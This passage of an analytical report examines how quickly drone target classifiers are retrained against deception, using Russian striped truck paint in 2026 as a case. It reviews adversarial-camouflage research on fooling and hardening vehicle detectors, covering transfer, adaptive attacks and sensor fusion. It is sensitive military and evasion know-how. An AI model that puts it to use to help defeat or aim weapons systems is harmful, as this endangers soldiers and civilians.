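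If a fleet has five kinds of onboard computer, engineers may have to translate the retrained model five times, once for each kind. DIU's page on AMMO lists translation for specific hardware as a separate stage. Latent AI, which supplied tools for AMMO, claims that updates reach the underwater drones in a few days, but that figure covers the whole process, not just translation.

Fitting the ZIR module to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month, because each type needs manual adjustments. Ukraine's drone fleet is unusually varied, and according to CSIS, the authorities approved 140 different systems in the first nine months of 2024. But each type needs fitting only once. After that, the manufacturer can in principle replace the module's classifier by copying a file.

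Copying a retrained model to a drone takes little time if there is a connection. A 20-megabyte model takes 160 seconds to send at one megabit per second. AMMO saved time mainly by making such a connection possible, so the Navy can now send a new model to an underwater drone when it surfaces, without lifting the drone out of the sea.

Many units have no reliable connection, especially when the enemy is jamming them. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions* (2024) describes another Navy project, which addressed this with software that lets uncrewed vehicles share data when they are cut off from headquarters. One of the companies supplied models that engineers can retrain on board the vehicles, across a mixed fleet. The final trial took place in Bahrain. Retraining on board would avoid the wait for a connection, but DIU doesn't say how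 long the retraining takes. Testing would also be harder, because vehicles that had collected different data could end up with different models.

Someone with authority also has to approve the new version. Domino claims AMMO achieved its six-day cycle while meeting the military's security requirements, but does not say how long approval took. The Navy could save much of this time by approving the process once and letting engineers release any version that passes fixed tests. In Ukraine, the wait for permission to use other equipment has ranged from a day to nine months.

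### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine's Avengers team learned early that a classifier can become outdated even if the enemy does nothing to fool it. In 2022, volunteers trained the first models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads used by Russian columns. CSIS reports that few vehicles passed the cameras after the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine. The team had to start again with drone footage, which showed the same vehicles from above and at many different sizes.

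The resulting collection now holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the army's system for sharing battlefield information. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would make only 46 hours of video, so the labelled frames are a tiny part of what the drones record. Even so, at 100 images a second, one processor would need 58 days to go through all of them 100 times. Engineers can shorten this by using more processors or fewer passes, but ISW reported in June 2025 that Ukraine was short of both computing power and people with AI experience.

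Companies can train models on this collection through a platform called Avengers Labs. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera and usual altitude, so that the training pictures resemble what the drone will see. Companies train their models without direct access to the databases, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. The government adopted the rules in March 2026, and the first companies had signed licences by August. Each company has to pass a check of its owners and business ties before it can start, but this should not delay every later update.

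A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on aerial targets such as the Shahed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June 2026. They use ordinary and thermal images to train interceptor drones. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, they can also test their models there, so each company doesn't need to collect its own test images.

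Foreign companies may have to wait for new examples. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Britain is inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Avengers Labs. To protect soldiers, the ministry removes identifying details from the data and holds it back for an undisclosed period. If it holds back pictures of a new disguise for a month, a British company that depends on them cannot start retraining until the month is over.

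The ministry's figures for data volume are more useful than its figures for performance. In August 2026 it said that its detection software processed more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. UNITED24 Media reported more than 50,000 in October, probably from an older ministry statement. By either figure, the army has plenty of footage to search for a new disguise.

The ministry also claims that the software detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. That figure cannot cover all targets, because nobody knows how many both the software and people missed. The ministry must have counted only targets that were eventually found, and that count is most likely to leave out the successfully disguised ones. It also gave a figure of about 70% in 2025, with an average detection time of 2.2 seconds. The repeated figure is no evidence that retraining has improved the software since then, although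 the Russians may also have become better at hiding.

New training data arrives every day, but drones may get new classifiers less often. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but gave no interval. The software that analyses video sent to DELTA should be the quickest to update, because engineers can replace it centrally for every unit that uses the service.

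Updating a classifier on board a drone takes more work, because someone has to copy the new version to every drone that carries it. Attack drones don't last long, so a manufacturer can put the new version in the next batch and let units use up the old ones. But a unit with a month's supply would then keep launching drones with the old classifier for up to a month, unless someone updated its stock by hand. In 2024 the army began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, out of about 2 million that Ukraine made that year. The government now wants computer vision on every drone at the front, which would mean far more drones to update.

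## What happened when Russia painted trucks to confuse drones?

In late May 2026, Russian army trucks began to appear with black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse the software on Ukrainian attack drones. A second pattern appeared within days. Neither side has published figures showing whether the paint saved any trucks, so any claim about how long it was effective is an estimate.

### The drone campaign of spring 2026

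The Russians were responding to a Ukrainian campaign against supply trucks far behind the front. The campaign's best-known weapon was the Hornet, a small propeller-driven attack drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy. It has a wingspan of 2.2 m, carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kg and costs about $6,000. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) dates the drone's arrival in Ukraine to spring 2025, a year earlier than RFE/RL does. The earlier date fits better with an officer's statement in June 2026 that the Azov corps, part of Ukraine's National Guard, had been receiving Hornets for almost a year (Altman, 2026, *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*).

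The basic Hornet could fly only about 50 km. The corps began testing a longer-range version in early winter and sent it into combat in January or February 2026. By June the corps's drones could reach 250 km, and the officer argued that Russia could not defend an area that large.

President Zelensky said strikes more than 20 km behind the front quadrupled between February and April, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reprinted France 24 article. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) cites an open-source group that counted more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May. On 27 May, Ukraine's defence minister announced a "logistics lockdown" of Russian forces, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign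 Assessment*.

The earliest known report of a striped truck came three days later. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* credits it to the news site Defense Express, which described a KamAZ truck. On 31 May, *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), on the Russian site www1.ru, presented the stripes as a defence against the Hornet. By 1 June, Newdick had found pictures of two makes of truck in two patterns, fairly straight stripes and leaf-like swirls, for *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026). The paint covered almost everything, including the wheels and tyres.

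Different units probably chose the stripes and the swirls at about the same time. RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might be the next step in an evolving disguise, but the photographs appeared only two days apart, which is too short for the Ukrainians to have learned to recognize the stripes and the Russians to have replaced them. Even in the US Navy's exercise, updating a classifier took most of a week. Soldiers may also have painted the trucks before the photographs appeared.

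Reports after June are sparse. In July, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) described the stripes as a current tactic. In September, Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026) gave figures for three months of Hornet attacks but did not mention paint. It is unclear whether the practice spread, stayed rare or stopped, and no strike on a painted truck has been publicly confirmed.

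### How the Hornet divides the work

A Hornet usually patrols along a road at a height of up to 200 m. Its software compares the vehicles in the camera image with a database. Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets* describes footage in which a target's on-screen label changed from "Manual" to "Unknown" and then to "Veh Arm", the label for an armoured vehicle. According to Shumlianskyi, the operator sees prompts about the type of target and decides which one to attack. The drone then steers itself into the target.

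Paint can interfere with the software's search for targets, but it is much less useful against the operator, who will notice a striped truck more easily than a plain green one. Once the operator has chosen the truck, the software only has to keep following it, and strong contrast may make this easier. Newdick also thinks the paint was meant to avoid detection during the search, not to stop the final attack.

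The software might also label a painted truck "Unknown", which could prompt the operator to look more closely. The disguise works best if the software doesn't mark the truck at all and the operator overlooks it. The operator may have too little time to notice it. The cameras typically pick out a target at 300–500 m, and a Hornet cruising at 100–120 km/h covers that distance in 9 to 18 seconds. The operator may also be overseeing several drones.

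Suppose the software flags 90% of ordinary trucks but only 40% of striped ones. An operator who watches one drone closely and spots 70% of the trucks the software misses will find 97% of the ordinary trucks and 82% of the striped ones. An operator who watches several drones and spots only 20% of the missed trucks will find 92% and 52%. In this example, the paint hides an extra 15 of every 100 trucks from the first operator and an extra 40 from the second.

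Accounts differ on whether a Hornet ever attacks without an operator's decision. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that supports military inventions, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. The Azov officer said the drone could recognise and attack a target by itself, but that the corps left the decision to the operator. A source close to the manufacturer told Janes (2026) that the company did not support fully autonomous target selection, though the source was discussing another of its drones, the Bumblebee. Rozouvan's source said most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting, but did not make clear who chose the targets. If a person makes the decision, the paint has to fool both the software and the operator.

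### Would paint confuse the software?

Geert De Cubber, the Belgian robotics specialist, thought the paint's effect depended on the drone's training data. He told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the drone's database would certainly affect its detector. He also said that military classifiers should be narrow, so that one trained on military buses does not generalise to school buses. But a narrow classifier can also take unfamiliar paint as a sign of a different kind of vehicle, which makes it easier to fool.

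Todd Humphreys, the Texas engineer, expected the paint to work better than many people realised, but only until engineers retrained the classifier. Both reasoned from how classifiers generally behave, and neither reported a test of the Hornet.

Russian military bloggers quoted by Charter 97 were more sceptical, even though the trucks were Russian. The channel Military Informant thought the stripes were unlikely to affect current algorithms, but said only experience would show whether they did. Kirill Fedorov considered them useless against a drone under manual control. The channel Two Majors joked that they would help only if the truck was driving in a herd of zebras. It also reported that the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok had easily recognised both the truck and the camouflage.

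The chatbot test is weak evidence for Two Majors' conclusion that the Hornet drone's "more primitive" vision would also cope with the paint. Chatbots run on large computers and have learned from an enormous variety of pictures, while the Hornet's classifier has to fit on a small onboard processor.

Distance also affects how much of the pattern appears in the image. If a camera produces an image 1,280 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees, a truck 8 m long takes up about 22 pixels at 400 m, and a stripe 30 cm wide takes up less than one. The stripes would blur into grey, so the truck would appear to have an unusual colour rather than a bold pattern. At 100 m each stripe would cover about three pixels, but the drone would normally have begun its attack by then. A lens with a narrower field of view would make the stripes visible from further away.

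In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), another France 24 article published by Modern Ghana, the Canadian researcher Branka Marijan said the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on thermal cameras, which detect heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute said much depended on how the drone combined input from its cameras and whether the paint reduced the truck's heat signature.

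This objection is weaker for the Hornet than for some other drones. Shumlianskyi writes that the Hornet has two daytime cameras, and that Russian reports of a thermal camera in early spring 2026 described an experiment. Ukraine's defence ministry says that AI in its mid-range drones can distinguish real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Even without a thermal camera, a classifier that relied on shape would be harder to fool with paint than one that relied on texture.

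Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not prevent strikes at all. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) gives no figures for this. A commander would have good reason to say this even if the paint worked, since admitting it would encourage the Russians to paint more trucks.

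### Did Ukraine retrain its classifiers?

Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and the Ukrainians were continuously adapting, but he had "no comment on the specifics". His statement does not confirm that anyone retrained a classifier. The Ukrainians might have adapted by telling operators to look out for stripes, which operators could have started doing the same day.

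The Azov officer said on 9 June that the corps roughly knew which countermeasures the Russians were working on and already had "countermeasures for their countermeasures". The officer did not say whether any of these concerned paint.

Ukraine might not have been able to retrain the Hornet by itself, regardless of what pictures its defence ministry had collected. Perennial Autonomy developed the targeting software in-house, so its engineers would probably have had to produce the new version. They may have done so quickly, since Russian industry sources cited by Shumlianskyi believe that the Hornet's design is promptly changed in response to combat experience. By Rozouvan's figure, Ukraine was using about 110 Hornets a day, so new drones could also have carried an update to the front quickly.

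Collecting enough pictures could have taken longer. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University told France 24 that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had encountered enough painted trucks. If Russia painted only a few trucks, that might take months, but the paint would protect only those few. Engineers might shorten the wait by using artificial images, and Newdick notes that developers can train such software quickly in a digital environment.

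### When the disguise becomes an identifying mark

Once a classifier has learned the stripes, they can make a truck easier to identify than ordinary green paint does. Ukrainian drones patrol roads that carry both civilian and military vehicles, so their software has to distinguish between the two. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like the painted trucks. Engineers could therefore train the software to recognize the pattern and classify any vehicle with it as hostile.

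Suppose 1,000 trucks use a road, of which 800 are civilian, 150 are plain military trucks and 50 are striped military trucks. A classifier that flags 90% of the plain military trucks and 5% of the civilian ones produces 135 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 23% of its alarms are false. If it also learns to flag 90% of the striped trucks, it finds 45 more, with hardly any extra false alarms as long as civilian trucks don't have similar patterns.

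That condition may not always hold. Marijan warned that if engineers trained the software too aggressively on one pattern, it might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. The Russians could also exploit such a classifier by painting stripes on wrecks to attract drones.

Chaff was still of some use after the Germans had adapted to it, but a truck that kept its stripes after the Ukrainians had learned to recognize them could be in more danger than if it had never been painted. The Russians would have to repaint every striped truck, not just introduce a new pattern on some of them.

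In June some Russian units tried to make military trucks look civilian instead. An adviser to the mayor of Mariupol reported on 7 June that soldiers were spraying trucks white and recolouring their tarpaulins, according to Euromaidan Press. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* describes a Ural army truck made to look like a commercial dump truck. Its driver wore civilian clothes, but it still had military number plates. By 15 June the partisan group Atesh was reporting more of these disguises near Crimea, according to *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes* (Litnarovych, 2026).

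A civilian disguise can deceive the operator as well as the software. It is also harder to use as an identifying mark, because real civilian trucks look the same. But civilian drivers would be in greater danger if operators became suspicious of every truck. The reports do not show that the Russians had given up on stripes, since the first report appeared only about a week after the first photographs of striped trucks.

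### Tyres on bombers

Russian forces had used a similar trick with aircraft, covering parked bombers with old tyres from about August 2023. The War Zone, the news site for which Newdick writes, suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera images with a stored image.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tyres in a discussion of AI models and data. She said many computer vision models had difficulty recognising a plane from above if there were tyres on its wings. Newdick treats this as confirmation of the site's theory. Moore's remarks support the idea that tyres can confuse software, but she gave no error rate and did not say that they had ever saved a bomber. She was describing a general weakness of such models, so her remarks do not show that the trick was still working against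 Ukrainian weapons after 13 months.

The tyres had one advantage over the stripes, because a missile that identifies its target by itself has no operator to see through the disguise. But bombers stand at known airfields, where satellites can photograph them with the tyres on. If the missile works by matching images, the attacker may need only a new stored picture of each aircraft rather than thousands of training examples.

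According to Newdick, Moore also suggested that programmers could spend an inordinate amount of time on such problems and gain very little once a new pattern appeared. A deception that saved few trucks or aircraft might still be worthwhile if it kept the other side's engineers busy.

### How long did the paint work?

Nobody has published a hit rate for Ukrainian drones against Russian trucks before and after painting. A Russian Telegram channel gave the Hornet a "success rate above 80%" before the stripes appeared, but France 24's account does not define success. In June RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that the French analyst Clément Molin had verified at least 500 strikes on Russian trucks and transport vehicles since 1 May. That figure does not include the trucks that got through or count painted trucks separately.

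An ordinary hit rate might also not reflect the effect of the paint. If the software overlooks a striped truck and the drone flies on, no miss is recorded because the drone never attacked. The best measure would be the share of trucks drones attacked among those they passed, calculated separately for painted and unpainted trucks. If drones normally attacked 80% of the trucks they passed and paint cut this to 60%, analysts would need records of about 80 trucks of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

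Videos of strikes can't provide those records, because units choose which ones to publish. The lack of confirmed strikes on painted trucks might mean that the paint worked or, equally, that few trucks were painted. Overall truck losses don't help much either, since the Russians were changing other defences at the same time. They put up nets and, according to the Azov officer, posted people with shotguns every 50 m along critical roads. By 20 June mobile fire teams were escorting fuel tankers to Crimea, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 20, 2026* (2026).

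Operators may have kept finding the trucks from the first day, in which case the paint never worked. If it did work and the Ukrainians responded by retraining their classifier, a reasonable guess is that it stayed effective for between a few weeks and two months. That allows about a week to update the classifier, and the rest to collect pictures and get the new version to the drones. The paint could have worked for longer if painted trucks were rare or nobody noticed that the software was missing them.

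## Does a retrained classifier also resist the next variant?

Retraining a classifier to defeat one paint pattern may not prepare it for the next. Suppose Ukrainian engineers retrain a classifier on pictures of striped trucks, and the Russians then switch to swirls. If the classifier has learned that black-and-white stripes mean "truck", it will miss the swirls, and the engineers will have to retrain it again. If it has learned to rely less on paint and more on the outline, wheels and cab, it will also recognise trucks painted with swirls, spots or other new patterns.

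Engineers can't simply choose between these outcomes. If every painted truck in the training set has stripes, the classifier can come to rely on the stripes to recognize them. Training pictures with many different patterns reduce this risk, because no single pattern then appears on all the painted trucks.

If each retraining takes five weeks and each repainting takes one, a deceiver has working paint five-sixths of the time when each retraining defeats only one pattern. Repainting with another pattern from the same family doesn't help if the first retraining covers the whole family.

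### What patterns do before any retraining

Soldiers can paint any pattern they like, or a computer can design one to lower a particular classifier's scores. Researchers mostly study computer-designed patterns, but no report on the Russian trucks mentions this kind of design.

Designed camouflage patterns can be much more effective against a detector than random ones. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tested splinter camouflage on computer-generated people. It measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The detector scored 59 to 70 on people in random patterns and 26 to 29 on people in designed ones. Recolouring the designed patterns removed most of their effect. Mud or fading might therefore weaken such a pattern on a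 truck, and a deceiver can't count on making an effective new variant by changing the colours.

Movement also weakens designed patterns. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) put several paint schemes on a simulated Audi and filmed it with virtual cameras. From a fixed, raised camera, the strongest published design kept the detector's score at 0 in all nine weather conditions. When the camera flew over the car, the score rose to 55, compared with 89 for a car in ordinary paint. A random pattern lowered the score from 89 to 64, more than two of the three published designs did. The published designs came from work on other detectors, and the test covered only one car and one detector, but it suggests that a crude pattern can have some effect on a passing drone's detector.

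Tests of printed patterns have given conflicting results. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patterns designed to fool a detector and photographed them on car roofs from above. The detector's scores fell to between 20% and 34% of normal, though the researchers had full knowledge of the detector. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patterns that cut a detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 on a computer cut it only to 0.88 once printed. Tests done only on a computer may therefore exaggerate the danger.

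### Retraining on pictures of vehicles

The retraining experiment in *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant one because it used cars seen from above. The researchers began with a version of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, and 780 labelled pictures from a camera overlooking a side street. They tested each retrained version on another 63 pictures, with and without designed patterns on the car roofs. They reported the average confidence score for all the cars rather than the share of cars detected. The usual threshold for a detection is 0.5.

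| Retraining | No pattern | Pattern designed for the original detector | Pattern designed for the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.14 | – |
| Ordinary pictures of the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| The same, plus random patches on the cars | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| The same, plus a stage with the backgrounds blacked out | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The pattern's useful life ends when retraining brings the score back above about 0.49, halfway between 0.14 and 0.83. Retraining on ordinary pictures did not raise the score that far. The full method, in the last row, did, even against a pattern the researchers designed specifically to defeat it. Its training pictures contained patches of random pixels instead of designed patterns, so the classifier had learned to cope with a family of patterns. When the researchers tried other ways of designing a pattern against it, the best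 one brought the score down to 0.48, just below that mark.

The method also worked in other settings. In pictures of a car park from a moving drone, it scored 0.73 on the old pattern and 0.71 on a new one, while ordinary retraining scored 0.55 and 0.43. With printed patterns on real cars, the scores were 0.75 and 0.38. But it performed worse with motion blur, scoring 0.65 on moving toy cars with no pattern, compared with 0.95 for ordinary retraining. A drone using it over a busy road might therefore miss more trucks with no pattern.

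Stein and colleagues used real military camouflage instead of designed patterns to test a detector that had to tell similar vehicles apart. Camouflage cut its average precision from 86.6 to 56.8. Using image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures raised average precision to 69.9, recovering 44% of the loss. The detector did no worse on vehicles without camouflage.

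Even plain black bars across the training pictures raised the score to 62.6. The bars look nothing like foliage or netting, so more than two-fifths of the improvement probably came from training the detector on partly hidden vehicles, which should help against many disguises.

The artificial camouflage worked best where the editing software could imitate the real thing. The score rose from 54 to 74 for foliage and from 60 to 75 for netting, but fell from 75 to 71 for multi-spectral camouflage, sheets meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The fall may be chance, since results varied by several points between runs, but the software clearly imitated the sheets badly. The researchers then adapted the software with 14 real photographs and used a larger share of artificial pictures. The score for the sheets rose to 80, while the score for all camouflage dropped to 65. Engineers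 can prepare in advance for disguises that their software can imitate, but they may need a few real photographs of an unfamiliar one.

### How wide is a family of patterns?

A classifier may resist every pattern of one type and still fail on another type. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained a detector on pictures of objects partly covered by small patches designed to fool detectors. They tested it on computer-generated people whose clothes were covered in a texture designed for the same purpose. Before the training, the detector scored 86 on people in ordinary clothes, but 0.2 and 0.3 on two such textures. Training on the patches raised the two texture scores to only 1.6 and 0.8.

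The researchers then added faint changes across the whole of each training picture and concentrated the patches where the detector was most sensitive. The scores rose to 60 and 56, although the training pictures still contained neither texture. But a detector of a different design, trained the same way, scored only 17 on one of the textures.

A truck painted from bumper to bumper resembles the clothing more than the patches, so a classifier trained on trucks with a few painted panels might still fail on it. Stripes and swirls probably belong to the same family, since both cover the vehicle without changing its outline, while nets and branches probably fall outside it because they break up the outline.

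Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found equally uneven results with another approach. They retrained three programs that look for suspicious patches in a picture so that the detector can ignore them, then tested the programs on two patterns left out of the training. On one pattern, the score for detecting people rose from 4 to 71 with one program, but only from 18 to 22 with another. The other four gains were between 21 and 30 points.

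These studies of people may not predict results for trucks. Phute and colleagues also designed patterns for ten kinds of simulated object, and hid a bus in eight of ten trials, a car in four of eight and a pedestrian in one of ten. They suggest that detectors recognise pedestrians mainly by their outline, whereas a bus has large surfaces for a pattern to cover. Trucks also have large surfaces, so patterns on them may be harder to counter by retraining.

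### Transfer between models

A pattern "transfers" when it was made against one model and also affects another. Transfer matters because a deceiver usually doesn't have the enemy's classifier to experiment on.

A pattern designed to fool one detector is more likely to fool another if the two are similar. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterns for hiding pedestrians. One designed for a version of YOLO succeeded 87% of the time against another version. YOLO patterns succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which works differently. Success rates also depended on the direction of transfer. Patterns designed for D-DETR, a third type of detector, succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO, but YOLO patterns succeeded only 16% to 62% of the time against D-DETR.

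A deceiver who doesn't know the enemy's model therefore can't predict whether a pattern will work most of the time or almost never, and may not find out afterward. When a drone flies past a painted truck, the crew can't tell whether the classifier missed it or the operator chose another target. If a drone crashed with its computer intact and engineers managed to extract the classifier, they could find out.

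Updating a model doesn't necessarily remove its weaknesses. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the pattern designed for the original detector still cut the score of the one retrained in the ordinary way from 0.96 to 0.36. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026), a study of cheating in online games, found that patterns designed for YOLO11 also fooled the newer YOLO12 and YOLO26, although the smallest ones became almost useless. An army that updates its classifier to recognise a new type of vehicle may still be fooled by an old deception.

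Newer models are sometimes more resistant. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) tested 280 patterns on 28 detectors and found that the recent YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 were among the hardest to fool. But YOLOv10's resistance did not last once designers targeted it. In the 2026 Fraunhofer study, which used patterns designed against one YOLOv10 model, another YOLOv10 model lost 51 points, more than any other detector. A large YOLOv9 model lost 18.

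Switching to a detector of a different design is more likely to defeat an old pattern than updating the existing one. But engineers would have to train and test the new detector on every target and adapt it to the drone's computer.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

Early defences against designed patterns have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) took its title from defences that hid the information attackers used without removing the underlying weakness. It argued that researchers should test every defence with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Compressing images before classifying them was one defence that failed such a test.

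Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen defences published at leading conferences. Their designers had already tested the defences against adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak. No single method broke all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that attackers had to tailor each attack by hand and could not automate the work. If that still held, each new variant would require skilled labour from the deceiver, but the conclusion predates AI agents that can do much of a programmer's work.

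Those two studies mainly concerned software that labels whole images and attackers who could alter any pixel. Soldiers can paint only the truck and don't control the light or the camera angle, which makes the defender's task easier.

Later work has also found that including designed patterns or disturbances in training is a defence that holds up better. Li and colleagues compared it with ten other defences, mostly filters that try to remove a pattern or suppress its effect. Against the adapted clothing textures, none of the ten scored above 6, while their method scored 60 and 56.

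Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attackers could still get around a large share of the defences tested. PAD, one defence that held up well, took about 30 seconds to process an image, and a Hornet would usually have reached its target by then.

Outsiders also need to test the recent successes. Wang's and Li's teams attacked their own defences, as the designers of the thirteen failed defences had done before 2020.

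### General image models

Some detectors start from models trained on huge collections of everyday pictures. Many of these are "open-vocabulary" detectors, which look for whatever a user names in words, such as "truck". Since they have learned from trucks in many colours and settings, they might recognise a striped one without retraining. The chatbots that identified a striped Russian truck and its camouflage are weak evidence for this.

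Stein and colleagues' experiment gives somewhat better evidence. They used a general model, GroundingDINO, to draw boxes around vehicles in their artificially camouflaged pictures, without training it on camouflage. People checked the boxes and corrected mistakes, but the researchers do not report how many. The vehicles were also close to the camera and mostly easy to see.

In the same experiment, the detector whose score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 under camouflage was also a GroundingDINO model, further trained on plain military vehicles. Its general training did not stop it from confusing one type of vehicle with another. That matters on roads with civilian traffic, where a detector must tell military trucks from civilian ones.

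General models have done badly on aerial images. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five of them on 3,592 such images without retraining. The best had an F1 score of 27.6%, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, and 69% of its detections were false. The detectors had to choose among 80 names, and they did far better when they had only about three to choose from. A drone that needs to distinguish only a few kinds of vehicle therefore has an easier task, but scores also varied widely between image collections.

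It is unclear whether such models can run on attack drones, which have limited power. General models are usually much larger than the small YOLO model that Wang and colleagues tested as an example of what suits a drone. That model takes up 5 megabytes, compared with 241 for the older YOLO they used elsewhere. After training with their method, the small model still resisted a pattern designed for the larger one, and its average score was 0.68 both with and without the pattern.

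Engineers could run the general model on recorded video at headquarters, rather than on the drone, to draw boxes around painted trucks. They could then use the corrected boxes to retrain the small classifier. This would shorten the labelling.

### What a second sensor adds

A thermal camera or a radar may find a truck that paint hides from an ordinary camera, much as the SN-2 radar found bombers despite chaff. But a drone that adds one of these sensors to an ordinary camera still uses the camera, which the paint can fool, so the benefit depends on how its software combines the two.

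Suppose the ordinary camera finds 90% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, while a thermal camera finds 80% of both, and their misses are unrelated. If the software reports a truck when either camera finds one, it finds 98% of plain trucks and 88% of striped ones. The paint then causes it to miss 10 more trucks in every 100, compared with 50 more for the ordinary camera alone. If both cameras must agree, the software finds 72% of plain trucks and 32% of striped ones, so the paint still causes 40 more misses.

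The more sensitive rule also produces more false alarms. If each camera wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles, the software flags almost 10% when either camera is enough, but only 0.25% when both must agree. An army that wants to avoid hitting civilians may prefer to require both cameras to agree, even though this makes the paint more effective.

Existing systems often gain less from a second sensor than they could. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs that combine a camera with a radar, using eight kinds of disturbance to the camera image and three to the radar data. It found that a second sensor does not automatically make a system robust, because the designs relied mainly on the camera and deceiving it could still mislead the whole system.

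A single pattern can also affect two sensors. *CDUPatch* (2025) and *MEC-Patch* (2026) both present patterns that disrupt detectors combining visible and infrared images, and *CDUPatch* included aerial images of vehicles. Such patterns are possible because a surface's colour and material also affect how it looks in infrared, so paint can slightly change a truck's thermal image even if nobody intended it to.

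The camera-radar study recommends that the software check the sensors against each other and rely less on one that seems to have failed. If a thermal camera shows a hot engine where the ordinary camera's classifier finds nothing, something may be wrong. A drone with a working link could send that picture back, and engineers would learn about the new paint without waiting for someone to notice a missed truck.

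## Which steps of the cycle does machine perception speed up, and which does it slow down?

Machine perception speeds up most of the work of countering a deception, because engineers can correct and copy a classifier faster than factories can build radars. But it can slow down the first step, noticing that something is wrong. Faster updates save at most the weeks or months that new equipment used to take, but a classifier can keep missing targets indefinitely if nobody notices.

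### The five steps compared

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) estimated how long each step would take if an enemy fooled a military classifier. They estimated days to weeks to devise a countermeasure, hours to update the software and weeks to train personnel. They gave no range for noticing the attack, calling the time "highly variable" because it depended on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

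The table compares dated examples from the radar war with what is known about classifiers.

| Step | Operators and radars, 1940–45 | Target classifiers | Effect of using a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | First night (chaff); at least 8 months (German homing on Monica) | Seconds if someone is watching the video; otherwise unknown | Often slower |
| Diagnosing | Already done (chaff); 11 weeks, including noticing (GEE) | No published figure; quick if a recorded picture shows the disguise | Usually faster |
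| Devising a fix | 3 days for new tactics, 17 for a demonstrated device (chaff); 10 weeks (GEE) | About a week to collect examples (Zvook), then hours or days to label and train | Faster than new equipment, slower than new tactics |
| Producing and testing | About 6 months, including fitting (SN-2) | No production; testing time unpublished | Faster |
| Distributing | 17 weeks (GEE jammers); up to 11 months after first use (Würzburg devices) | Minutes with a connection; up to a month if units use up old stock first | Faster |

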